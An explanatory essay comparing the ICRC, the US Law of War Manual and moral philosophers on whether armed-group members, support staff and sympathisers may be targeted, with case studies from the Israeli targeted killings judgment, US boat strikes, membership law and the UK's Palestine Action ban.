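A regular army's cook is a lawful target even if the enemy knows he only cooks, but on the ICRC's reading the Front's cook is not, even if the enemy knows he belongs to the Front. Schmitt uses this contrast to argue that the guidance upsets the balance between the two sides. He sees no sense in giving civilian status to someone who joins a group that exists to fight. *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) describes the same mismatch for support staff in general.

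Melzer's guidance compares the Front's cook with a civilian contractor who caters for an army, whom an enemy may not target merely for feeding soldiers. On this view, the cook would become a target if he also took on a lasting role as a fighter. If he only joined tonight's ambush, he would be a target until he returned from it. Living in the camp also puts him at risk, because the enemy may bomb the fighters there even if the attack kills him too, provided that it counts him as a civilian when it weighs the expected harm.

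Whether the Front's cook is more like the army cook or the caterer depends on more than his job title. Maddocks (2024), in *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, points out that soldiers in supporting roles are targets because the army has trained them to fight, whereas contractors are neither trained nor expected to fight. The Front's cook has never carried a weapon, so he resembles the caterer. If the Front trained all its members and could order him to fight tomorrow, he would be much more like the army cook. The Department of Defense's argument about sleeping soldiers, that a commander can give them a combat role at any time, would then apply to him too.

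### The US manual's signs of membership

The Department of Defense's manual distinguishes formal from functional members of an armed group, and either kind of membership makes a person a target. Formal membership may be shown by a rank, an oath, a uniform, a tattoo or an application form. Where a group hides its members or has no formal structure, a person may still be a functional member. Signs of this include fighting for the group often or intensively, as well as the support work already mentioned. The manual excludes people who merely sympathise with a group's aims, because they aren't integrated into it.

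The table shows whether an enemy may attack each person while he is asleep at home.

| Person | ICRC | US manual | Schmitt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook in a regular army | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fighter with a standing role in the Front | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Villager who joins the Front's ambushes every week but has never enlisted | Only if the pattern shows a lasting role | Yes, if he fights often or intensively enough | Yes, until he clearly stops |
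| Member who builds bombs for the Front's general stock | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Front's cook | No | Yes, if his work resembles an army's support services | Yes |

Maddocks, a former British Army lawyer who teaches at West Point, thinks the ICRC overlooks people whose work is essential to a group's fighting strength, such as those who repeatedly smuggle weapons to it. But she has doubts about the manual's list of signs, many of which come from American court cases about prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. In those cases, judges decided whether the government could detain a man, which the law allows on wider grounds than killing him. US courts also tend to defer to the government on national security.

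The evidence in those cases was sometimes indirect. According to the manual's notes, one court considered it significant that a man had bought a series of one-way plane tickets with cash, as recruits travelling to join the Taliban did. The inference may be reasonable for a foreigner who flew to Afghanistan in 2001, but Maddocks warns that such signs may be weak evidence in other conflicts. Where an armed group governs territory, local people may have no choice but to use its guesthouses and paths. Some groups also have political or social wings whose staff take no part in the fighting.

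She also finds a new imbalance, in the opposite direction from Schmitt's. A regular army's contractors and civilian officials keep their protection, but the manual allows soldiers to treat people as part of an armed group if they accompany and support it. Someone could therefore be targeted for work that wouldn't make him a target if he did it for a state.

Maddocks would also delete the manual's references to hostile intent. In ordinary military orders, "hostile intent" describes what a person is about to do, such as raising a rifle, and it justifies shooting him at that moment. The manual uses the phrase for something a man acquires by belonging to a group and keeps while asleep, which confuses a rule about conduct with a rule about membership. A member's intentions are irrelevant to his membership anyway, since a man forced to fight is as open to attack as a volunteer.

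### The Israeli targeted killings judgment

The Supreme Court of Israel dealt with many of these questions in 2006, three years before the ICRC published its guidance. In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, two human rights groups challenged the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The government argued that the words "for such time" came from a treaty Israel hadn't joined and that they weren't part of customary law. Schmitt reports that the judges replied that the issue was how to interpret the words, not whether they were customary.

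The government also asked the judges to recognise "unlawful combatants" as a third category besides soldiers and civilians. The court found too little support for this category in existing law. It treated militants as civilians who lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, but it interpreted "for such time" broadly. Someone who fights once or sporadically and then breaks away regains his protection, but someone who joins an armed organisation and commits a chain of attacks doesn't regain it between them, because the court regarded the rest after one attack as preparation for the next.

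Under this reading, the Front's fighter is still a civilian, but if last week's ambush was one of a series, he doesn't regain his protection between attacks, and the army may attack him while he sleeps. The court also counted planning attacks or sending others to carry them out as direct participation. It didn't count selling fighters food or medicine, giving general logistical help, donating money or spreading propaganda, so the cook would keep his protection.

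The judges attached conditions to targeted killing, some of which don't apply to an attack on a soldier. The army must have well-founded information about who the target is and what he has done. It may not kill him if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. An independent investigation must follow the attack. The army must also weigh the expected harm to bystanders, as it must when it attacks soldiers. The court did not approve or prohibit targeted killing in general, and left each case to be judged on its facts.

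The ICRC later adopted a milder version of the rule about arrest. Its guidance gives the example of an insurgent commander who visits relatives in government-controlled territory unarmed. He remains a lawful target, but if the police can easily arrest him, killing him may be more than military necessity allows. Schmitt says this may be the most heavily criticised part of the guidance. In his view, the detailed rules of war already take necessity into account, and states don't in practice accept it as an additional requirement for an attack.

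### When there is doubt

The first Additional Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. The ICRC extends this presumption to doubt about whether a civilian's act amounts to direct participation and whether someone has become a member of an armed group. The ICRC doesn't require the certainty of a criminal trial, and the law doesn't set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be.

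Schmitt thinks this presumption makes continuous combat function unnecessary. He argues that if the worry is that soldiers will mistake civilians for members, the law already requires them to hold fire when they aren't sure. He is right about mistakes, but the presumption can only resolve doubt about whether someone meets a criterion, and doesn't help choose the criterion. The Front's cook is undoubtedly a member of the Front, so the presumption doesn't protect him under a rule that makes all members targets. Under the ICRC's rule, it protects him unless there is good evidence that he also fights.

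Schmitt also distinguishes doubt from mistake. An attacker who has no reason to suspect that a fighter has quit isn't in doubt, and doesn't break the law by attacking him. How many mistaken attacks this excuses depends on how thoroughly the attacker must first check whether the fighter has quit. Under the US manual, a former member has to show clearly that he has left. Maddocks questions whether this is consistent with the manual's requirement that commanders take feasible precautions to verify a target.

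In the original text of its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it issued an update on "Presumption of Civilian Status", according to the title of an article listed on Just Security's page about the manual. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

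### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Since September 2, 2025, the US military has been blowing up boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. The campaign tests whether a government can make an organisation's members targets by designating the organisation as an enemy.

On November 30, 2026, the US military killed six people in a strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean. That attack brought the Associated Press's count of the dead to at least 246, according to NDTV Profit's *US Strikes 'Narco-Trafficking’ Vessel In Caribbean, Six Killed* (2026). CNN counted at least 249 dead and at least 81 vessels destroyed, according to Scripps News' *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*. The military says at least 26 people survived the initial strikes. US forces briefly held at least three of them before returning them to their home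 countries. Searches failed to find about 23 others, who are presumed dead.

The US government told Congress that the country is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, and it calls the people killed in its strikes "unlawful combatants". It claims that a classified Justice Department finding allows lethal strikes without court review. It also describes the strikes as self-defence against groups that smuggle drugs into the country, and President Trump says they reduce fatal overdoses.

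Some members of Congress and human rights groups answer that suspected traffickers should face prosecution, as they did under the earlier policy of intercepting boats. DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) reports that some military law scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. Critics also point out that smugglers usually bring fentanyl, which causes many of the overdoses, overland from Mexico. That objection concerns the policy's effectiveness, and the strikes wouldn't become lawful if the boats did carry fentanyl.

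In February 2025, the State Department designated a number of Latin American cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. Under US law, this allows the government to freeze their assets and prosecute people who give them material support, but it doesn't authorise anyone to kill their members. Senior US officials can separately declare a force "hostile", after which soldiers may attack its members without first seeing a hostile act. This declaration determines what the soldiers' orders permit but, like any designation, it can't establish the facts that the law of war requires (see the earlier discussion of *Who Counts as a Combatant*).

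The most important of those facts is whether there is an armed conflict. International courts look for violence of a certain intensity between organised sides. The ICRC treats violence that falls short of this as a matter for law enforcement, whether a government regards the perpetrators as terrorists, pirates or gangsters. US officials say that no American service members have been harmed in the strikes, which is hard to reconcile with two sides fighting each other. The classified finding may contain a better argument, but nobody outside the government can assess it.

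Even if there were an armed conflict and everyone on a boat were smuggling cocaine, they wouldn't be taking a direct part in hostilities under the ICRC's tests. The drugs may eventually kill people, which could satisfy the first test, but only after other people had sold the cocaine and users had taken it, so the smuggling doesn't cause the deaths in one step. Smugglers also normally work for profit, not to help one side defeat another. Nor would they have a continuous combat function, since the ICRC excludes even people who smuggle weapons for an armed group, unless they do it for a specific operation.

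The US manual's approach is more favourable to the government, because smugglers might count as a cartel's equivalent of an army's support services. But the manual applies this reasoning only to armed groups that are "engaged in hostilities", so the argument still depends on whether there is a conflict. Calling the dead "unlawful combatants" doesn't avoid that question, because the term describes people who fight without the right to do so, and the government would first have to show that they were fighting.

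Identifying the people on board is also a problem. After the latest strike, US Southern Command said that the boat was on "established narco-trafficking routes" and that "confirmed intelligence" showed it was involved in the trade. The first claim resembles the manual's sign about clandestine routes, which comes from cases about recruits on their way to the Taliban, but fishermen and ferry passengers may use the same waters as smugglers. Both claims are about the boat, whereas a membership rule would require evidence about each of the six people, whom the military has not named. According to CNN, the government has published no evidence that the boats it struck carried drugs or that the people on them belonged to cartels.

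In September 2026 Ben Saul, an independent expert serving as UN special rapporteur, called the strikes unlawful and said they plausibly amount to crimes against humanity. His view isn't binding on the United States. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) describes two lawsuits over the campaign. In one, the families of two Trinidadian men who died in a strike on October 14, 2025 sued the government for wrongful death in Massachusetts in January 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Constitutional Rights represent them.

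Ecuadorian fishermen filed the other case in a federal court in Pittsburgh in November 2026. It is the first brought by survivors of a strike. They allege that in March two armed drones from a US vessel hit their boat with 17 crew on board, severely burning two of them. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat a few hours earlier and found no contraband. If the fishermen's account is correct, they were not smugglers, so whether smugglers are combatants has no bearing on whether the United States could lawfully attack them.

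## The moral arguments for conduct and for membership

If a drone crew kills the Front's cook, lawyers can disagree about whether the crew broke the law, because the ICRC and the US manual differ on who may be targeted. Moral philosophers ask what could justify killing him. Some think only something he has done could make him a legitimate target. Others think an attacker in war may treat all members of a fighting force alike.

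### The argument for conduct

The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the best-known case for conduct in his book *Killing in War* (2009). It rests on three premises:

1. It is wrong to kill people deliberately unless they are liable to attack, except perhaps to prevent a catastrophe.
2. People become liable only by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to others.
3. Belonging to a group does not by itself make anyone responsible for such a threat.

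If all three are true, an army may not kill anyone merely for being a member.

A person is "liable" to be attacked when he has lost the right not to be, which is different from deserving to die. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, explains that liability arises only when harm is unavoidable and must fall on one person or another. Suppose a man does something that carries a tiny risk to others, and through bad luck he will kill a stranger unless she kills him first. He isn't to blame, but he is liable because he is slightly responsible for the danger and she isn't responsible at all. Liability also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how much the person contributes to it, what he could foresee, what excuses he has, whether others are more responsible, and how far harming him would reduce the danger.

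On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), soldiers lose their right to life by fighting, so soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. McMahan objects in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* that being dangerous isn't enough to lose that right. A victim who fights back against a murderer also becomes dangerous to him, but the murderer doesn't gain a right to kill her in self-defence. Walzer accepts this for bank robbers who shoot guards. He thinks war is different because states pressure and persuade people to fight, but McMahan answers that this gives soldiers at most an excuse. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's review of his book *Killing in War*, McMahan complains that on the usual view leaders can make foreigners' rights disappear "simply by commanding their armies to attack them".

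McMahan's argument creates a problem for anyone writing a conduct rule. It implies that ambushing soldiers makes the Front's fighters liable only if the soldiers aren't the wrongdoers. If the soldiers have come to drive villagers off their land, the fighters may be defending people who have every right to be there. A list of acts can't settle which side is in the wrong, and nearly every army believes its own cause is just. McMahan therefore accepts that the law has to treat both sides alike, even though he thinks they aren't morally equal.

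### Joining, readiness and complicity

Critics can reply that joining a group is itself an act. This is a good reply if the group only plans ambushes, because each new member knowingly makes it stronger. The reply is weaker if the group also runs clinics and the new member is a nurse. Whether joining makes someone responsible for a threat depends on what the group does and what that person agreed to do for it. The reply also doesn't support rules based on birth or kinship, since the sleeping fighter's brother never joined anything.

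Members may also be ready to fight even if they never have, and McMahan accepts much of this argument. Most soldiers never kill anyone, but they go armed into a war zone and would kill rather than let the enemy kill them or their comrades. He thinks they are liable because they knowingly put innocent people at serious risk, even if by luck they never fire a shot. He thinks the same of many support troops, such as the crew who keep an aircraft carrier's planes flying, and adds that most support troops have also trained to fight.

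On this account, the Front's fighter can be liable even while he sleeps, if the Front's cause is unjust. McMahan's argument therefore supports a definition based on function at least as well as one based on a list of recent acts. It doesn't settle whether the cook is liable. He helps the fighters on purpose, but he may never intend to fight, and killing him would do little to stop an ambush if the fighters can cook for themselves.

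People may also share responsibility for what they do together. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes a problem that the philosopher Christopher Kutz tries to solve. Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. But a group can do terrible harm even when no single member makes a difference. Suppose 1,000 people each give the Front $10 towards a mortar that costs $9,000. The Front could have bought it without any one of them, so on the usual assumption none of them is accountable for the shelling. Kutz instead holds people accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own share made a difference.

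This is a convincing reason to blame the donors, and perhaps to fine them or make them compensate the victims, but a poor reason to kill them, because killing a donor doesn't remove the mortar. McMahan holds that people aren't liable to be killed if killing them would be ineffective, even if they culpably supported the war. Complicity also depends on what someone meant to take part in, which a membership list or payment record may not show.

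### How much responsibility is enough?

Seth Lazar, in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), poses a dilemma for McMahan. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many civilians who vote for an unjust war or pay taxes towards it are liable too. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers aren't liable either, because they contribute little or have good excuses, and hardly any army could fight without wronging them.

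McMahan thinks the difference between soldiers and civilians is large enough to avoid both results. He compares civilians to ordinary drivers, who put him at slight risk whenever he crosses the road, and soldiers to a driver who intends to run him over on sight. A single vote or tax payment almost never decides whether a particular person dies. Killing a taxpayer would shorten the war only by frightening others into surrender, which would use the taxpayer's death as a tool.

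This answer works well for taxpayers but less well for soldiers who have good excuses. McMahan has to say that blame isn't necessary for liability. Lazar, in *A Reply to McMahan*, sets a higher threshold for liability and accepts that even people on the unjust side often won't be liable.

Other critics doubt that responsibility is necessary. McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* discusses a case in which a villain pushes a man off a cliff. The man will crush someone lying below unless she impales him on her umbrella. Most people think she may do so, although he isn't responsible for falling. Tadros, in *Duty and Liability* (2012), also finds McMahan's responsibility condition too restrictive. But even if posing a threat is sometimes enough, it doesn't follow that membership is enough. The falling man is about to land on someone, whereas a member of the Front may not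 be dangerous to anyone.

### The argument for membership

The case for membership also has three premises, but only the first is about the people under attack. The other two are about which rule works best.

1. An armed group is dangerous as a whole, even if few of its members would be dangerous alone.
2. A clear public line between members and everyone else prevents more mistakes than case-by-case judgement.
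3. Attackers can seldom prove what a particular person has done.

Walzer defends the idea of a collective threat by comparing an army with civilian society. An army trains and organises its members for one purpose. Even unarmed soldiers have learned to use weapons, and they work closely with armed ones. Civilian society includes small children, and its members have many different purposes. An ambush is a collective threat in this sense, because the lookout, the driver and the gunman could achieve little separately.

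McMahan objects that armies do many things unrelated to fighting, even in wartime. He imagines army accountants, lawyers and doctors who normally work on local matters at home and are spending one night at a base to visit friends. If membership makes them targets, commandos are permitted to kill them in their beds to terrify the troops. Walzer answers that armies don't regularly house such people apart from combat troops, and that he would have to worry about this if they did. He also exempts army medics because they relieve suffering, so even he judges some members by what they do.

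His argument is about how a group is organised, so it covers the Front's members only if the Front trains and uses them all as an army would.

### When a clear line prevents mistakes

A clear line, such as a uniform, can protect harmless people from being misjudged. Suppose a camp holds 100 soldiers, five of them harmless, and 900 harmless villagers live around it. If attackers shoot only people in uniform, the five harmless soldiers are the only harmless people at risk. If they shoot anyone who seems dangerous, they would misjudge some of the 905 harmless people.

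| Rule | Mistakes about individuals | Harmless people attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack anyone in uniform | None | 5 |
| Attack anyone who seems dangerous | 2% of all harmless people | about 18 |
| Attack anyone who seems dangerous | 0.2% of all harmless people | about 2 |
| Attack members of a group that wears no uniform | 2% of villagers mistaken for members | 23 |

The uniform rule does better if the attackers misjudge more than about 0.55 per cent of harmless people (5 ÷ 905). But the advantage disappears if they have to guess who belongs, because they then attack villagers whom they mistake for members as well as the five harmless members. The figures exclude dangerous people whom the attackers wrongly spare, which would matter a great deal to the attackers.

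The legal philosopher Adil Haque defends the law of war on similar grounds. He argues that soldiers are more likely to do what morality requires if they follow the law than if they rely on intuition and judge each person separately. On this defence, a rule would lose its justification if it led soldiers to kill more people wrongly. Haque also rejects the common reading that the law gives soldiers in an unjust war a right to kill, since a killing that the law does not forbid can still be wrong.

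In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, Blum (2010) argues that the current law sacrifices too many soldiers. She describes it as a bargain that protects civilians by making every soldier a target, regardless of his role or how little danger he poses. She would keep the distinction between soldiers and civilians but add a test of threat, so that attackers spare soldiers who pose no real danger. She would also require attackers to use the least harmful means. The threat test avoids the main problem with case-by-case judgement because it can only remove people from the set of targets. In the example, it could save some of the five harmless soldiers without exposing any villagers. It does put attackers at risk if they spare someone they should have stopped.

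The argument for a clear line gives little support to a secret score. People can stay away from a uniform or a marked barracks, and anyone can see whether an attacker has respected the line. Nobody in the Front's valley can know that the model's line is set at 80 out of 100, or notice when an officer moves it to 70.

### Acting without proof

Attackers often have to act without knowing what an individual has done. Walzer and McMahan disagreed about what this meant for the 1991 Gulf War. McMahan thought the US-led coalition should have taken more risks to spare Iraqi conscripts than to spare the Republican Guard, whose members had volunteered. Walzer asked how a commander could explain that to troops facing both in the same battle. He also pointed out that McMahan was judging whole divisions rather than individuals, even though some conscripts were enthusiastic and some guardsmen had little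 choice.

McMahan answers that soldiers may act on reasonable presumptions about individuals. Suppose they know that about 95 per cent of the enemy's soldiers are liable to be attacked but can't tell which. He thinks they may still attack, partly because the other 5 per cent chose to enter a war zone looking like people who would kill. Soldiers who pose no threat also draw fire away from those who do.

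Neither reason applies to most people a system selects by mistake. A man whose calls resemble a fighter's hasn't chosen to look dangerous and may not know that he does. If a list is 95 per cent accurate, the 5 per cent listed by mistake may therefore have a much stronger complaint than McMahan's harmless soldiers.

Presumptions can also bring identity back into a theory that excludes it. McMahan imagines an army that can attack only one of two equally valuable military targets, and either attack would kill civilians nearby. One target is in a district whose people mostly share the government's ethnicity, religion and politics, and have influenced its decision to fight. The other is in a district where an ethnic minority is in revolt. He thinks the army should attack the first, because people there probably bear more responsibility for the war. Responsibility is still the criterion, but the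 army infers it from where people live, which in this example is linked to ethnicity. An attack based on that presumption could also kill a government supporter's child or a dissident neighbour.

### Are states moving towards individual responsibility?

Issacharoff and Pildes (2013), in *Targeted Warfare*, argue that states increasingly justify force by what a particular enemy has done. Against terrorist groups, an army has to ask whether a particular person carried out a certain act or holds a certain role. One reason is that where nobody wears a uniform, it may be easier to prove that a man planted a bomb than that he joined the group. Lack of evidence, usually an argument for defining targets by membership, can then be an argument for defining them by conduct.

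Issacharoff and Pildes also argue that precise weapons create new duties. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Issacharoff and Pildes suggest that "can" sometimes implies "ought", so an army that can distinguish more carefully may have a duty to do so.

Issacharoff and Pildes cite the Obama administration's "kill list" as part of their evidence. According to reporting they cite, officials could take five or six sessions to approve a name, and removed people who no longer seemed to pose an imminent threat. Officials also preferred to target leaders over foot soldiers. Issacharoff and Pildes suggest that similar distinctions could govern detention, so that a government might hold the planners of the September 11 attacks indefinitely but not a low-level courier. They recognise that such decisions start to resemble criminal verdicts,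 which leads critics to ask why soldiers are making them instead of judges.

Issacharoff and Pildes describe a change in practice outside active battlefields, not a settled rule of law, and the record since then is mixed. According to +972's sources, the Israeli army moved in the opposite direction after October 7, expanding its targets from a few senior operatives to everyone in Hamas's military wing. The US government defends its boat strikes largely by saying that the dead belonged to cartels. Even the Obama administration for a time counted men killed by its drones as combatants by default.

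Software can score people one by one, as Lavender reportedly did, without anyone judging each person's responsibility. An army can still treat everyone above the threshold alike.

### What cheap surveillance would change

Walzer suggested that some traditional theorists might change their minds about bombing residential areas if a bomb could kill only adult warmongers, though he didn't expect anyone to build one. McMahan replied that a theorist who would accept such a bomb, even hypothetically, has already abandoned the view that civilians are never liable to attack.

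The premise that proof is seldom available depends most directly on how hard it is to gather information. If a drone films an ambush and follows the men home, the army knows what each of them did and no longer needs membership as a substitute for proof.

The argument for a clear line depends only partly on the risk of misjudging people. Better information could reduce the share of misjudged people below the 0.55 per cent in the example. But a clear line also restrains soldiers who are angry, frightened or under pressure to find more targets. Better sensors don't remove those pressures and may make it easier to find a reason to attack someone.

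Data cannot settle whether a threat posed by a group makes every member a legitimate target, or whether only members responsible for the threat are liable to attack. Surveillance might show how many meals a group's cook prepares and for whom, but not whether that work is enough to justify killing him.

Data that is easy to collect also doesn't always provide the facts these moral principles require. Phone records show whom a man called, but applying McMahan's account requires knowing whether he would shoot, whether he had a choice and what he understood about the group's plans. If an army gets far more data but still can't answer those questions, it may only become more confident in its answers to the wrong questions.

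When surveillance supplies the relevant facts, it strengthens the case for defining targets by conduct. If an army can find out in a minute that a man is only a cook, it can't defend killing him by saying that such checks are impractical. These facts also make Blum's test of threat easier to apply. But watching everyone is itself open to moral objection, since most of the people watched have done nothing that could justify it.

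### Killing, freezing and deleting

Philosophers developed these arguments mainly to judge when killing is justified, and they don't carry over unchanged to milder measures. Airport staff search passengers who have done nothing wrong, and few people think a search is justified only if the passenger is morally liable to it. A company needs a good reason to delete a post, but it doesn't have to show that the author has lost a basic right.

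Slight responsibility can also justify a small burden when it couldn't justify a large one. McMahan describes a man who, with minimal responsibility, will paralyse someone unless she paralyses him. If she could instead leave him the use of his arms by losing one of her own fingers, McMahan thinks she must accept that loss. When people can divide a harm, the slightly responsible person should bear a larger share but not all of it. The sympathiser who praises the Front's attacks may make someone slightly more likely to join. That is far too little to justify killing the sympathiser, but it could justify deleting his post.

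Deletion is also more direct than killing, because it removes the material that might persuade a recruit, whereas killing a sympathiser would disarm nobody. This favours a rule about conduct, since a recruitment video can do the same damage whoever uploads it, while a fighter's photograph of a meal probably does none. A company might still close the fighter's account because he could later use it for recruitment. This is the argument from readiness again, but it is easier to accept when a mistake means someone loses an account rather than their life.

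The case for a clear line is also stronger for content moderation than for air strikes. Moderators have to make many decisions quickly, users can read a published rule, and a company can restore a post after an appeal. A rule that is too broad for air strikes may be tolerable for posts, as long as appeals work. But small harms add up. If a company wrongly deletes thousands of reports about a war, the public loses information that individual appeals may not restore in time.

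Some measures short of killing still do serious harm. A frozen bank account may leave a family unable to buy medicine, and detention can take years that nobody can give back. The justification has to match the harm, so it doesn't automatically carry over when one system reuses another's label. Suppose a company marks the sympathiser as a "supporter" when it deletes his post, and an army later uses that mark as evidence of membership. The army would then be choosing whom to kill partly on the basis of a decision that required only enough evidence to remove a post.

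## Members, supporters and sympathisers

"Supporter" can mean someone who repairs the Front's trucks or someone who only hopes it wins. In *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court accepted that support can be practical, meaning tangible help, or "intellectual", meaning approval or endorsement. Posts that praise a group are evidence only of intellectual support.

Involvement with a group comes in degrees. A person can privately hope the Front wins, praise it in public, send it money, do work for it, join it, and then organise or fight for it. Not everyone takes these steps in order. For example, someone who cooks for the Front may never have praised it. Courts agree that private belief is not a crime, but they disagree about almost every later step.

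### Joining with knowledge and intent

After the Second World War, the Allies had to decide what to do about millions of people who had belonged to Nazi organisations. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg could declare an organisation criminal. National courts could then try people for having belonged to it and impose penalties up to death. The defendants could not dispute that the organisation was criminal.

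In its 1946 judgment, the tribunal warned that this procedure could cause great injustice. It compared a criminal organisation to a conspiracy, in which people cooperate for criminal purposes, and concluded that "membership alone is not enough". It excluded people who hadn't known about the organisation's criminal purposes or acts, and people whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part in crimes. It also excluded typists, janitors and others with purely routine jobs in the Gestapo, the secret police, but made no such exception for the SS. A volunteer who knew about the SS's crimes was therefore covered even if he only worked as a cook.

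These conditions make membership more like conduct, because the member must have chosen to join or stay while knowing what the group did. The US Supreme Court went further in *Scales v. United States* (1961). Junius Scales had chaired the Communist Party in North and South Carolina. A federal law made it a crime to belong to an organisation while knowing that it advocated overthrowing the government by force. By five votes to four, the court upheld his six-year sentence, but it read the law as also requiring that the member be active and intend the violent overthrow himself.

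Justice Harlan, writing for the majority in *Scales*, reasoned that guilt is personal. A state that punishes someone for his connection to other people's crimes has to show that the connection is substantial, and membership on paper isn't enough. On the same day, in *Noto v. United States*, the court overturned another Communist's conviction because the evidence was insufficient. It warned that a loose standard of proof could lead courts to punish people who sympathised with a group's lawful aims but didn't want violence. Justice Douglas, who dissented in *Scales*, objected that prosecutors hadn't accused Scales of a single illegal act.

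Five years later, Douglas wrote the majority opinion in *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966). Barbara Elfbrandt, a teacher and a Quaker, had refused to take Arizona's loyalty oath because she couldn't find out what it meant. Under the state's law, an employee who took the oath and knowingly belonged to the Communist Party, or to any group that had the violent overthrow of the government as one of its purposes, could lose her job and face prosecution for perjury. The court struck the law down, again by five to four, because it covered members who didn't share the unlawful purpose. Douglas thought members who neither share a group's unlawful aims nor take part in its unlawful activities pose no threat.

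Suppose the Front's cook joined freely and knows about the ambushes, but stays for the wages and doesn't care who wins. He meets Nuremberg's general test of knowing and voluntary membership but fails the *Scales* test, because he lacks the intent it also requires. The camp's phone records might show that he is active, but not what he intends.

Douglas was also too confident that members who don't share a group's aims are harmless. They can still make an armed group stronger by cooking for it or keeping its accounts. The US government later used a similar argument to successfully defend a law against helping terrorist groups.

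### Praise and peaceful help in the United States

American law protects speakers more than helpers. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally, where he said there might be "revengeance" if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

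This is a conduct rule for speech. The same man could lawfully defend political violence in a pamphlet but not urge an armed crowd outside a police station to burn it down. The Front's sympathiser, who posts praise after the attacks, would almost certainly be protected.

The rules for helpers are much stricter. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that fought the Turkish state, to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations. The United States had designated the PKK a foreign terrorist organisation. Federal law prohibits giving such organisations material support, which includes money, weapons, training and expert advice. To break this law, a helper need only know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism.

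In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the government could prohibit this training. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy, which helps it recruit and raise money. He added that the PKK could use what it learned about negotiation to buy time and prepare new attacks. But he stressed that the law doesn't prohibit membership, or praise from people who act independently of the group.

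Justice Breyer answered in dissent that the government had no evidence that teaching the PKK to petition the UN would free money for weapons. He added that the argument about legitimacy has no natural limit, since independent praise, which the majority left lawful, also makes a group look legitimate. The statute is also inconsistent about freeing resources, because it exempts medicine even though a truckload of free medicine saves an armed group more money than a seminar on international law does.

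The legal limits therefore don't follow the scale of involvement. If the United States designated the Front, the cook could lawfully belong to it but could go to prison for cooking under its orders, whatever he thought of its cause. The shopkeeper's payments would also be material support, although the threats against him raise the separate question of coercion.

### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

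British law criminalises membership of a proscribed (designated) organisation and some kinds of praise. The Home Secretary may proscribe an organisation that she believes is concerned in terrorism, which the law defines to include serious damage to property if it is meant to advance a political cause and to influence the government or intimidate the public.

Palestine Action, founded in 2020, broke into and damaged the premises of companies it accused of arming Israel, mainly the defence firm Elbit Systems. In June 2025, activists broke into a Royal Air Force base and damaged two planes with spray paint. The UK government's ban on the group took effect on July 5. Lawyers for the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, said officials had assessed only three of its 385 actions as terrorism (The Straits Times, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*, 2026).

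After a ban, it is a crime to:

- belong to the organisation or claim to belong to it
- invite other people to support it
- express an opinion that supports it, while being reckless about whether this will encourage the audience to support it
- wear, carry or display something in public that arouses reasonable suspicion of being a member or supporter

The first three offences carry up to 14 years in prison. According to TRT World, the maximum for the last is six months.

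Parliament added the third offence in 2019 because some speakers had learned to praise banned groups without inviting anyone to support them. The fourth offence comes close to punishing people for looking like supporters. A flag would normally be only an indicator of support, but here the suspicion it arouses is part of the offence. Since a 2022 UK Supreme Court ruling about people who had carried PKK flags, prosecutors haven't had to prove that the person meant to arouse that suspicion.

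In the first month of the ban, police relied mostly on this last offence. Counter Terrorism Policing (2025) counted 221 arrests by August 7: 162 for displaying articles or publishing images of them, 58 for inviting or expressing support or arranging meetings, and one for membership. By June 2026 the total had reached 3,600, more than a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and by November it had passed 4,000.

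Many of the people arrested held signs reading "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." The first sentence is lawful, but the second can be a crime because it endorses the organisation. The UK Supreme Court explained this distinction in *R v ABJ* with the example that someone may support a united Ireland without supporting the IRA.

*R v ABJ* concerned two people whom prosecutors had charged with expressing support for Hamas. One was a young woman who told a rally in Brighton on October 8, 2023 that the previous day's breakout from Gaza was "so beautiful and inspiring to see". The other was a man who stood outside Downing Street with a placard that quoted a historian and Tony Blair on Hamas, and announced that he supported armed resistance. Neither had yet stood trial, so the judges didn't decide whether they were guilty. They set out what a jury would have to find:

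1. The words, as people would naturally have understood them in the circumstances, supported the organisation itself.
2. The speaker knew this.
3. The words created a risk that someone in the intended audience would be encouraged to support the organisation.
4. The speaker knew about the risk, and taking it was unreasonable.

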